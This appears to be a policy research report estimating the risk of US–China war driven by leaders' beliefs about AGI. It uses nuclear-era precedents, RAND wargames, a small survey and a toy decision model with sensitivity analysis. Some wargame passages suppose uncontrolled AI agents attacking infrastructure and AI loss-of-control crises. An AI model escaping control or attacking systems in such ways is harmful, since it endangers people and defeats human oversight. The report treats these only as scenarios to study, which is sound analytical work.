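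Early in the Cold War, American officials considered preventive war against the Soviet Union. In 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that the planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender, and the Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun Western Europe. NSC-68 said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. In 1953 President Eisenhower asked his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. The following year he asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins. His administration formally rejected preventive war before the end of 1954.

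Trachtenberg also argues that beliefs about the shifting balance affected decisions short of preventive war. American leaders were cautious in the winter of 1950–51, when they felt weak, and became more willing to risk escalation as their rearmament took effect. An estimate that covered only preventive war would leave out this effect, even though a leader who takes more risks in an ordinary crisis can also end up at war.

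### China's first bomb

President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe what his government considered doing about it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff examined options including blockade, sabotage and air strikes, and officials discussed landing commandos from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

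Under Lyndon Johnson, a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, argued that a few Chinese bombs would change very little, because China would still be far weaker than the United States and would have good reason not to use them. He also doubted that the United States had found all the important facilities, and thought China could rebuild whatever an attack destroyed. On 15 September 1964 the president's senior advisers decided they would rather see a Chinese test than start an unprovoked attack. They left open the possibility of striking the programme if the two countries were already fighting over something else.

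China tested its bomb a month later. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but the fallout showed that it used enriched uranium, and they had thought the enrichment plant was unfinished. An attack on plutonium production would therefore not have stopped the first bomb. The larger fear, that the test would make China uncontrollably aggressive, was also wrong, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

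In *All Options on the Table* (2021), Rachel Whitlark finds that the beliefs presidents and prime ministers bring to office help explain who considers using force. These beliefs concern how dangerous the spread of nuclear weapons is and whether a particular adversary can be deterred. She contrasts Kennedy with Johnson, who had many of the same advisers and faced the same Chinese nuclear programme but was much less alarmed about a Chinese bomb.

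Whitlark looks for evidence of leaders' beliefs from before they took office. This avoids a common circular argument, in which an analyst infers a leader's beliefs from the decision to attack and then uses those beliefs to explain the attack. Other factors could still explain a leader's decision. By September 1964, for example, Johnson had an election in two months and a growing war in Vietnam, and the Soviet government had already refused to help. The method would also be hard to apply to AGI, because most current leaders said very little about it before they came to power.

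### Two governments that attacked

American leaders attacked Iraq in 2003, after intelligence agencies told them in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and might have a bomb within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. After the invasion, Charles Duelfer's inspectors found that Iraq had ended that programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

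Bad intelligence was only part of the reason for the Iraq war. The attacks of September 2001 had made American leaders less willing to accept a small chance of disaster. The journalist Ron Suskind reports that Vice-President Cheney told officials to treat even a 1% chance that terrorists would get a nuclear weapon as a certainty when deciding how to respond. Someone who applied that rule to Iraq would have attacked even if the danger were very unlikely, so more accurate intelligence would hardly have mattered unless it had ruled the danger out. In August 2004 President Bush said he would still have invaded, knowing what he knew by then.

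Bush's officials also underestimated how long the war would last. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, doubted in February 2003 that it would last six months, but American troops stayed until 2011. Duelfer concluded that Saddam Hussein, who no longer had weapons of mass destruction, left the matter in doubt because he wanted Iran to think he still had some. His behaviour would be hard to explain with a model that included only the United States and Iraq.

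#### A president who overruled his intelligence chief

Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. On 17 June, four days after Israel began bombing Iran, reporters reminded President Trump of her testimony. He replied that he didn't care what she had said and thought Iran was very close to having a weapon. Three days later he said she was wrong. On 22 June American aircraft and submarines struck nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

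The two of them were partly talking about different things. Gabbard's testimony was mainly about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb, and she also told Congress that its stock of enriched uranium was unusually large. International inspectors estimated that Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. One could therefore believe both that Iran had made no decision and that it could have a bomb soon after making one. (Gabbard herself later said that Iran could assemble a weapon within weeks to months if it chose to finish the job.)

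An analyst who took the agencies' published assessment as Trump's own belief would still have judged him less alarmed than he said he was. Of the four cases, Iran therefore gives the clearest support for modelling the leader separately from the intelligence agencies. But it doesn't show that a change in Trump's belief about Iran's progress caused the attack. Israel had already damaged Iran's air defences, which made an American strike easier and safer. Trump had also said for years that Iran must never have a bomb, as Whitlark's theory would predict for a president who used force. And a president who has decided to attack has good reason to describe the threat as urgent.

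The results were hard to establish even afterwards. Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman later said one to two years. Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. Leaders who expected limited retaliation were right this time, which may encourage others to expect the same from a much stronger opponent.

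### What the wider record adds

Four well-known cases can't supply a rate of attack, because historians write about dramatic decisions. For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. Washington would see all three conditions in its relationship with China, whose troops fought American troops in Korea.

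Actual attacks in that period include the Allied raids on heavy-water production in occupied Norway, Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq's raids on Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr, and American bombing of Iraq in 1991. All of these except Israel's raid took place during wars already under way. In 1964, Johnson's advisers likewise kept the option of striking China's nuclear programme if war broke out for another reason. If leaders treat AI programmes similarly, much of the risk to data centres would come from a war that began over another issue, such as Taiwan. An analyst would then need one probability of attack for peacetime and a much higher one for wartime.

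Cases of "serious consideration" are hard to count because staff officers write plans for many attacks that no leader wants, and some real discussions remain hidden in closed archives. The United States has opened more records than China or Russia, so it may look more inclined to consider preventive attack than it is.

Past attacks are also evidence about whether force works. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), argues that Israel's raid on Iraq pushed Saddam into a secret weapons programme with far more resources than before. Israel's leaders had thought they were removing a threat. In the AI equivalent, a rival would respond to a strike on commercial data centres by starting a secret military project.

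#### How wrong were the estimates?

In *Misestimation* (2014), Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount reviewed American estimates of other countries' nuclear programmes and found that analysts had overestimated some and underestimated others. The cases above include both kinds of error.

| Programme | American estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | July 1949: a bomb most probably in mid-1953 | First test in August 1949 |
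| China | August 1964: a test probably after the end of the year | First test in October 1964 |
| Iraq | October 2002: a bomb possible within the decade | No active programme since 1991 |

A model that let leaders only exaggerate a rival's progress would leave out the first two rows. One error can also lead to another. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American analysts missed much of Iraq's effort to enrich uranium, and inspectors found it only after the fighting. Having underestimated Saddam once, analysts had reason to distrust a lack of evidence the next time. A model that drew each year's intelligence error independently at random would miss this connection. For AI, a single surprise advance by a Chinese laboratory could lead American agencies to overestimate later ones.

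Nuclear estimates could eventually be checked against clear evidence, because an atomic explosion leaves radioactive debris that other countries can collect. But two governments could disagree for years about whether a rival's system counted as AGI. Past nuclear errors are therefore a poor guide to how large errors about AI will be, though they are a reason not to assume there will be none.

### When the target has nuclear weapons

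Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither did China when Kennedy's advisers were planning. Fuhrmann and Kreps limited their study to targets without nuclear weapons. But the United States and China can now each destroy the other's cities.

The nearest precedent may be the Soviet Union's confrontation with China in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March. In August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Historians still disagree about whether the threat was serious or only meant to frighten China into talks. The Soviet Union did not attack, although China's nuclear force was tiny and could barely reach the western Soviet Union.

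Adding the risk of a nuclear exchange to the two-period case shows how much nuclear weapons matter. Suppose, again with hypothetical numbers, that the attacker loses the usual 0.1 from war and that a nuclear exchange would add a loss of 5, or five times everything the two states divide today. If the leader sees a 2% chance of an exchange, the expected loss from war is 0.2 and the attack threshold is 71%. If the leader sees a 5% chance, the expected loss is 0.35, and no belief about AGI would justify an attack. The decision therefore depends on the leader's belief about escalation, which hardly mattered in Iraq.

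The record on covert sabotage is less reassuring. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which journalists traced to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand of Iran's centrifuges without causing a war. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried a similar attack on North Korea but failed because it couldn't get into the isolated network. North Korea had tested its first nuclear device in 2006, so if the report is right, a government has already tried to sabotage the weapons programme of a nuclear-armed rival. Modellers should not assume that the restraint of 1969 extends to malware.

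The older cases are still useful for understanding how leaders form and act on beliefs. A president can overrule an intelligence chief whether or not the rival has missiles, and analysts can overcorrect after a surprise. But the older cases are not a reliable guide to how often such beliefs would lead to an open attack today.

### Putting people into an AI crisis

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, 10 to 16 people typically play the president's senior national security advisers. They meet for two hours, without preparation, to discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Halfway through, they learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse, and respond again. Four of the scenarios are relevant to conflict with China.

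| Scenario | Runs | The crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claims to have reached it |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | A Chinese AI system begins closing the holes through which the United States spies on Chinese networks |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Someone attacks vehicles, robots and power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles |
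| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits American anger about AI, and the campaign grows into physical attacks on AI infrastructure |

In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues found that players disagreed about the danger of AI itself as well as the first-mover advantage. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players also wanted a quick way to tell whether an AGI would give a lasting advantage, and they had to judge how much to believe China's 12-month timetable and the American company's claim.

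This fits the theory well, but the players already held their beliefs before the game. Someone who distrusted China may have been more likely both to see a first-mover advantage and to recommend a tough response. To test whether the belief caused the recommendation, RAND would have to assign the belief at random, for instance by telling half the groups in a briefing that AGI would be decisive and the other half that it would not.

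#### Readiness to escalate without good intelligence

The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes RAND's six Cyber Surprise sessions in 2025, which brought together RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials. In the scenario, a Chinese AI system patched China's networks while cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telephone companies, and disrupted Taiwan just before a typhoon. Many players wanted to sabotage the system or use whatever access to Chinese networks remained. Several called the choice "use-it-or-lose-it", and some suggested stealing the model.

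They recommended this without reliable intelligence on what the Chinese system could do or how good comparable American models were. They also didn't know whether China had ordered the attacks, had lost control of its AI, or was not involved. Robert Johnson's doubts about missing targets had been a reason for caution in 1964, but in these sessions the fear of a lasting loss seems to have outweighed similar doubts.

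The scenario created much of that pressure. American access was disappearing day by day, so the sabotage option would have become worthless if players had waited. They might have been more patient if the change had been slower or if they had had better ways to retaliate later. The sessions are good evidence that experienced people will consider escalation when an opportunity is closing, but they don't show how often a real AI breakthrough would close one.

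#### Who did it?

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a game in which the players didn't know at first who had attacked. The response they recommended depended heavily on whom they suspected. If it was China, they thought the attack would be an act of war and wanted to get ahead of Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks.

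No government could easily do all of these at once. Mobilising around Taiwan would have made cooperation with Beijing nearly impossible. In the second half, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had launched the attack. Fear of further attacks also made players favour more aggressive responses. The players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening military communications and isolating suspect data centres.

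Most models of an AGI race leave out leaders' beliefs about blame. A leader may attack because they blame a rival for something its AI did, or something no AI did, without any view on who will reach AGI first. Such an attack would be retaliation rather than prevention, but it would still count as a war between the United States and China.

The four runs had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. The third run had one official and 11 analysts, and the fourth had only officials. Comparing these two runs would prove very little about whether officials behave differently, because there are only two groups to compare. Smith and colleagues also changed the scenario slightly between runs and looked for themes common to all four.

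In Societal Warfare, players also struggled to decide who was behind the campaign in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to tell apart, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*. The designers had made China responsible, so the danger was acting too late rather than acting against the wrong country, as in Robot Insurgency.

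The Day After exercises can't test what happens when each side guesses at the other's beliefs, because all the participants play the American side and the facilitators decide what China does. The exercises were meant instead to find the capabilities and plans that a government might want before a crisis. The same is true of RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which pools 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026, including runs of Cyber Surprise.

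### Games about stopping a rival

RAND has also built a game, Breakwater, about the decision to attack. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) uses the game to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI, how beliefs about the course and timing of AI affect their tolerance for risk, and what makes the competition more or less stable. Building a war-risk model requires answers to almost exactly these questions. But RAND offers its findings from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so it would be premature to use them as measurements.

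An older game, Intelligence Rising, usually has four teams representing governments such as those of China and the United States, along with other players in the AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports its developers' observation that governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the front-runner from deploying a radically transformative AI. The developers had become more concerned about this over time. Cutting off the supply of chips slowed AI in the game without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. In these attacks the aggressor is the state that is behind, whereas Burdette and Demelash expect a state protecting its own monopoly to be more dangerous. The game's results would conflict with that expectation only if the game also gave its leading teams a real monopoly to protect.

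Players in these games sometimes choose to strike, but a percentage would not be much more informative. Players know that nobody will die, and a strike is more interesting to play than another round of talks. They may also want to show the designers that they understand the danger. On the other hand, people who play advisers don't feel the pressure of a real president demanding options, so it isn't obvious that games always exaggerate the risk.

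The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, has worked on related questions. In its game *AI Gone Awry*, people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities faced a growing crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and had to decide how to use a new AI tool. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, lists the game as running from August 2023 to November 2024. Because the game is about using AI in a crisis, it bears on how a war over Taiwan might escalate rather than on whether a state would attack a rival's laboratories. In October 2025, Hoover held a public panel on AI and future US–China crises, where its experts and guests discussed scenarios. The panel is useful for finding ideas but produced no results to count.

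### Would you order the strike?

In one small randomised experiment, a researcher asked 42 members of an online forum's chat channel how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on AI in four ways over the next 100 years. About half first read a crisis scenario and had to say whether, as the American president, they would authorise an immediate military strike. In the scenario, China's AI was improving itself rapidly and would soon control the country's armed forces, no more useful intelligence would arrive in time, and the national security team unanimously recommended the strike.

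| Cooperation within 100 years | Without the scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement against using AI to make new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust joint pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research in a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

People who had read about the crisis gave higher estimates for every kind of cooperation. In a combined test, a difference this large had a 4% chance of arising by luck. The author suggests that vivid scenarios might encourage cooperation before a crisis rather than become self-fulfilling.

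A sample of 42 people from one forum is weak support for these conclusions. Each person's four answers are probably correlated, so the four rows are much closer to one result than to four. The control group read nothing in place of the scenario, so any alarming story might have had the same effect. Forecasting more cooperation also doesn't show that a person has become more cooperative, since they may simply have concluded that governments will be frightened into a deal.

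Of those who read the scenario, 38% authorised the strike. If 21 people read it, that is eight people, with a margin of error from about 20% to 60%. The scenario had no version with weaker intelligence or divided advisers, so the figure can't show how much either belief or advice mattered. It is also a poor estimate of the probability that a president would attack, because respondents were answering an online survey rather than deciding whether to risk nuclear war.

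### What can go into a model?

Past cases and exercises both suggest that leaders take more interest in attacking when they expect a large and lasting loss of power, when they think the rival can't be deterred, and when they expect to suffer few losses from using force. The historical evidence is stronger because it comes from real leaders facing real consequences. The exercises also provide evidence that people make this connection about AI, which was not certain from the nuclear cases.

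Frequencies are much harder to get.

| What a modeller might want to set | Past cases | AI exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Whether fear of a lasting loss makes attack more likely | Direction | Direction, weakly |
| How often intelligence misjudges a rival's programme | Rough frequency for nuclear programmes | Neither |
| How often states attack a programme in a country without nuclear weapons | Rough frequency | Neither |
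| How often states openly attack the programme of a nuclear-armed rival | Neither | Neither |
| The level of belief at which a leader attacks | Neither | Neither so far |

The superpowers did not attack each other's nuclear programmes, but this is weak evidence that the fourth row is too pessimistic, because very few episodes came close enough to count. Suppose there were five in which one nuclear power seriously considered an open attack on another's programme, and none led to an attack. Even if the true rate of attack were 45%, all five would end without one about one time in 20. With 20 such episodes, more than have occurred, the equivalent rate would be 14%.

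Exercises could provide better evidence if researchers ran them as experiments. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* distinguishes analytic wargames from exploratory and teaching games. Analytic wargames control the variables, test particular hypotheses and are run often enough for statistical analysis. To tell whether a briefing that AGI is decisive raises the rate of attack from 20% to 40%, researchers would need about 80 groups with the briefing and 80 without. With ten people per group, the experiment would need about 1,600 participants, few of whom could be former cabinet members.

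Language models could play the same crisis thousands of times for very little money. But when GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played both sides of a simulated nuclear crisis in early 2026, they approached it very differently. The rate of attack in such a simulation would therefore depend on which model the researcher picked, and nobody yet knows which of them, if any, behaves like a president. Researchers could instead test individual officials with short written scenarios, varying one belief at a time. This would be cheaper than convening 160 groups, and the participants would be closer to the people who make these decisions.

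## How much do belief parameters change a war-risk estimate?

Past cases and exercises don't show how strong a leader's belief must be before they attack, but an analyst can still build a small model and see how much its estimate changes with different inputs. The model below is this report's own illustration. It leaves out most of what a government would consider, and its inputs are hypothetical unless noted.

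### One leader and one rule

Suppose a leader judges a preventive attack worthwhile when

r × s × e × L > C.

- r is the leader's belief about progress, here the probability that the rival reaches AGI first.
- s is the leader's belief about stakes.
- e is the chance the leader gives to the attack working.
- L is the loss the leader expects if the rival gains a decisive advantage.
- C is the cost the leader expects from attacking, including the risk of nuclear escalation.

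The leader expects to lose r × s × L by waiting, and an attack would prevent a share e of that loss. Unlike the two-period case, this rule does not include concessions by the rival, so a smaller fear is enough to justify an attack.

With r and e both at 0.5, L at 100 and C at 10, an attack is worth 25 × s to the leader, who loses 10 by attacking, so the attack threshold is s = 0.4.

Multiplying the beliefs assumes that each one matters more when the others are high. Clark quotes a passage from Burdette and Demelash, on expectations of a decisive, rapid and durable advantage, that fits this assumption. Adding the beliefs instead would allow a leader to attack because of the stakes alone, even if the rival had no chance of reaching AGI.

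A modeller who knew s could predict the leader's choice, because a leader at 0.39 waits and one at 0.41 attacks. But nobody outside the leadership knows s, so the modeller has to give it a distribution. This involves two different probabilities, the leader's about AGI and the modeller's about the leader.

A beta distribution is convenient because it covers values between 0 and 1. Beta(2,8) has a mean of 0.2, Beta(3,7) 0.3 and Beta(4,6) 0.4. The table gives the chance that the leader's belief is above the threshold.

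| Attack threshold | Mean belief 0.2 | Mean belief 0.3 | Mean belief 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 74% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 46% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 7% | 23% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 9% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.4% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

At the original threshold of 0.4, increasing the mean from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the chance of crossing from 7% to 48%. Two analysts could easily differ by that much about Xi or Trump. Doubling C or halving r moves the threshold to 0.8, which cuts the 48% to 0.3%. The choice of mean makes the largest difference in percentage points when the threshold is near 0.3. The relative difference is largest at high thresholds, where both chances are small but one may be a hundred times the other.

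The estimate also depends on how sure the modeller is of the leader's belief. With the mean held at 0.2, the chance that the belief crosses the threshold falls from 7% to 2% if the modeller is fairly sure and uses the narrower Beta(4,16), and rises to 13% if the modeller is less sure and uses Beta(1,4). When the mean is below the threshold, a wider distribution raises the estimate because more of it lies above the threshold. RAND's podcast episode *AGI Rideout* (2026) gives some reason to keep the distribution wide. In it, David Frelinger says that countries in this contest behave rather unpredictably because the contest is all about expectations of the future, and he mentions "self-induced fears" about what AGI will do.

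### Two more points of nuclear fear

The cost C also depends on the leader's belief about the chance of a nuclear exchange. Suppose the attack costs 5 if the conflict stays limited, and a nuclear exchange would add 500, five times the loss from the rival's decisive advantage. A leader who sees a 1% chance of an exchange expects a cost of 10. At 3% the expected cost is 20, the same doubling that cut the estimate from 48% to 0.3%. Above 4%, no belief about the stakes would justify an attack. An analyst who knows a leader's views on AGI well could still get the estimate badly wrong by misjudging the leader's perceived chance of an exchange by two percentage points.

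Tan gives a published threshold of the same general kind, for a first strike against a nuclear power. He uses it as a contrast with his race to deploy AGI, in which the cost of catastrophe drops out. A strike on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres is closer to the first-strike case, since the victim can retaliate. The strike pays when winning is worth more than

[I + (1 − π) × D] / π,

where I is the cost of launching it, D the damage from retaliation, and π the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal first. With I = 1, D = 100 and π = 0.9, victory has to be worth about 12. If π falls by half to 0.45, victory has to be worth about 124, ten times as much.

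In the rule used here, halving the chance of success only doubles the threshold. Tan's model differs because the attacker suffers the damage D only if the strike fails, so a lower chance of success both reduces the expected gain and raises the expected damage. The illustration can make the same assumption. If the attacker loses 20 when the attack fails and nothing when it succeeds, the threshold is still 0.4 when e is 0.5.

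| Believed chance of success | Chance of crossing if C is always 10 | Chance of crossing if only failure costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 50% | 48% | 48% |
| 75% | 80% | 98% |

The mean belief about the stakes is 0.4 throughout. The difference between the two right-hand columns comes from the formula, so a modeller who varied only the inputs would miss it.

### Adding the other capital

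If the second government's leader uses the same rule and has the same threshold, the risk in the table is the chance that at least one of the two leaders crosses it.

| Attack threshold | Means 0.4 and 0.2 | Both 0.3 | Both 0.4, independent | Both 0.4, moving together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95% | 93% | 99% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 71% | 93% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 41% | 73% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 17% | 44% | 25% |
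| 0.6 | 10% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The first two columns have the same average belief, but giving both leaders that average lowers the estimated risk at every threshold, by about a fifth at 0.4 and about half at 0.6. This is because one leader is enough to start an attack, and averaging understates the alarm of the more alarmed leader.

The last two columns differ only in how the two leaders' beliefs are related. If they are independent, the chance that at least one leader crosses a threshold of 0.4 is 73%. If they always move together, the chance is 48%, the same as for one leader alone. In a third case, where one leader is most alarmed exactly when the other is calmest, the chance rises to 97%.

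Whether the US and Chinese governments' beliefs move together or in opposite directions depends on what the beliefs are about. Views about the stakes probably move together, since a spectacular demonstration would impress both governments. Views about progress are more likely to move in opposite directions, because news that China has caught up would alarm Washington and reassure Beijing. Modelling either belief as independent across the two governments is therefore probably a mistake.

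Second-order beliefs can move the threshold itself. Suppose a leader thinks there is an even chance that the rival will start the same war anyway. Only half of the cost of 10 then counts as the price of attacking, so the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and a leader with a mean belief of 0.4 is above it 91% of the time instead of 48%. (This assumes that the war would cost the same whoever began it.)

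All these figures describe beliefs at one moment, whereas a war-risk estimate covers a period. For a leader with a mean belief of 0.2, the 7% would become 52% over ten years if the leader formed a completely new view each year, but would stay at 7% if the view never changed. Leaders sometimes change their minds, and elections and successions replace them, so the ten-year figure lies somewhere between 7% and 52%.

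### From an alarmed leader to a war

The table's 52% is the chance that at least one leader would judge an attack worthwhile. For a war to follow, that leader also needs an opportunity, such as a known target and a weapon that can reach it. The leader then has to order the attack, which many would not do even after deciding it was worthwhile. Finally, the attack has to escalate.

Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 30% chance of an opportunity, a 20% chance that a convinced leader with an opportunity gives the order, and a 30% chance that the attack leads to war. Multiplying these gives 1.8%. Multiplying that by 52% gives a 0.9% chance of war over the period, and using the averaged beliefs instead gives 0.7%. For a single leader, changing the mean belief from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the chance of war from 0.13% to 0.87%.

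A sevenfold change matters even if the risk stays below 1%, because it adds 0.7 percentage points to the chance of war between two nuclear powers. The inputs in the last step of the calculation are as uncertain as the beliefs, and changing the 20% input to 60% would triple every result.

The multiplication also assumes that the later steps don't depend on how alarmed the leader is, but they surely do. A leader far above the threshold will look harder for an opportunity and hesitate less to give the order, while one just above it may wait for another intelligence report. If only the most convinced leaders act, the estimate is more sensitive to belief than these figures suggest.

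Some steps should use actual capability, and some should use both.

| Step | What leaders believe | What is actually the case |
|---|---|---|
| Judging an attack worthwhile | All five inputs | Matters only through the evidence leaders receive |
| Having an opportunity | Whether advisers think they have found the targets | Where the chips, models and staff are, and what weapons can reach them |
| Giving the order | Confidence in the intelligence, and fear of blame | The chain of command and any legal checks |
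| Damaging the programme | Nothing | Defences, backups and spare capacity |
| Escalating to war | Whom the victim blames, and what each side expects next | The forces that survive, and how fast each side can respond |

Using the wrong column can reduce the estimated risk to zero. Suppose the leader thinks an attack has a 50% chance of working when the true figure is 10%. If the modeller enters the true figure in the decision rule, the threshold comes out at 2. No probability can exceed 1, so the estimated risk of attack is zero. But the leader acts on the 50% belief, and is still above the resulting threshold 48% of the time. The 10% belongs in the fourth row, where it means the attack would probably fail.

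### Changing one input, or all of them

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to changes in a model's output. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues distinguish it from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Both require the modeller to vary the inputs over their full ranges.

Most modellers change one input at a time and hold the rest fixed, and the tables above do much the same. This method is easy to follow and makes it clear which input caused a jump in the output. But the result depends on the values chosen for the other inputs, as four cases from the first table show.

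| | Expected cost 10 | Expected cost 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean belief 0.2** | 7% | 0.002% |
| **Mean belief 0.4** | 48% | 0.3% |

The effect of each input depends on the value of the other. At the upper right, with the weaker belief and the higher cost, strengthening the belief alone brings the chance of war to 0.3%, and lowering the cost alone brings it to 7%. Changing both brings it to 48%, far more than the two separate changes would suggest. An analyst who changed one input at a time from the upper right would therefore conclude that the belief about stakes is almost irrelevant, while one who started at the lower left would conclude that both inputs matter a great deal.

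*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* gives a geometric proof that changing one input at a time is inefficient. If every input is scaled to the same range, the possible combinations fill a cube with the starting values at its centre. Changing one input at a time reaches only points on the lines from the centre to the faces, all of which lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that fills 79% of a square. With five inputs, the number the rule has for one leader, it fills 16% of the space, and with ten, for two leaders, it fills a quarter of 1%. The unexplored corners contain the cases where several inputs are extreme together, which are the cases in which leaders go to war. Saltelli and colleagues found that 42% of the highly cited papers in their review failed to explore the inputs properly.

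Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once. The modeller draws a value for each input from its range, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times to see how widely the results vary. Variance-based methods then divide the variance, a measure of that spread, among the inputs. An input's first-order Sobol' index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the modeller learned that input's true value.

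With only four equally likely cases, the variance can be divided up by hand. Learning the expected cost would remove 47% of it, and learning the mean belief would remove 27%. The remaining 26% comes from the interaction, the extra effect of combining a strong belief with a low cost. The mean belief therefore accounts for about half the variation, alone or in combination with cost, even though it seemed irrelevant when varied from one corner.

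These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs as much as on the model. Because r, e and L are multiplied together, doubling any one of them has the same effect, so none is more important in the formula itself. Their percentages differ because the modeller is more uncertain about some inputs than others. The expected cost ranges from almost nothing for deniable malware to hundreds in these units for a nuclear war, so with realistic ranges it would probably account for most of the variance.

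### Beliefs that come in bundles

So far the inputs have varied independently, but a leader's beliefs probably don't. A president convinced that AGI is decisive may also come to believe that one clean strike would settle the matter, because the alternative is too frightening. That president would see high stakes but expect war to do little harm. An anxious president may instead fear both AGI and nuclear war, and so expect great harm from war while holding the same strong belief about the stakes.

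Suppose the two inputs match one of these patterns 80% of the time. Each value of each input is still equally likely on its own, so a table of one-at-a-time tests would not change.

| How belief and expected cost are related | Average chance of crossing |
|---|---|
| The more convinced leader usually expects the lower cost | 20% |
| Unrelated | 14% |
| The more convinced leader usually expects the higher cost | 8% |

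Changing one input at a time can't reveal this difference because the other input stays fixed. The method also gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones. In the first row, a convinced leader who expects a high cost occurs only one time in ten, but that combination fills a quarter of the cells in the one-at-a-time table.

Correlation also makes the Sobol' indices harder to interpret. In the first row, learning the mean belief would remove 65% of the variance and learning the cost would remove 75%. These add up to 140% because learning one also tells the modeller a good deal about the other. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) warns that with correlated inputs the indices may overstate or understate each input's contribution. The indices are still informative, but *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026)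 explains that one can no longer read them as percentages of the variance explained.

The usual remedy is the Shapley effect, which adapts Lloyd Shapley's 1953 game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. An input's Shapley effect is the variance removed when the modeller learns that input, averaged over every order in which the modeller could learn the inputs. In the example, belief removes 65% of the variance if learned first and 25% if learned second, so its effect is 45%. The cost accounts for the other 55%. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017) describes the method as allocating the joint contribution of a group of inputs to its individual members.

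Engineers estimate the probability that a structure will cross a failure threshold, which resembles the probability that a leader will cross an attack threshold. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) extends Shapley effects to such problems when inputs are correlated. Engineers can often measure these correlations, but for national leaders the modeller has to guess them. Even a correct Shapley effect doesn't show what would happen if someone changed a leader's mind, since an input can have a nonzero Shapley effect merely through its correlation with another input that influences the result.

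### What forecasters have published

A search found no forecasts of the probability of war between the United States and China that vary what the two countries' leaders believe about AGI. The search didn't cover every question on platforms such as Metaculus, so one may exist. Published work comes close in several ways.

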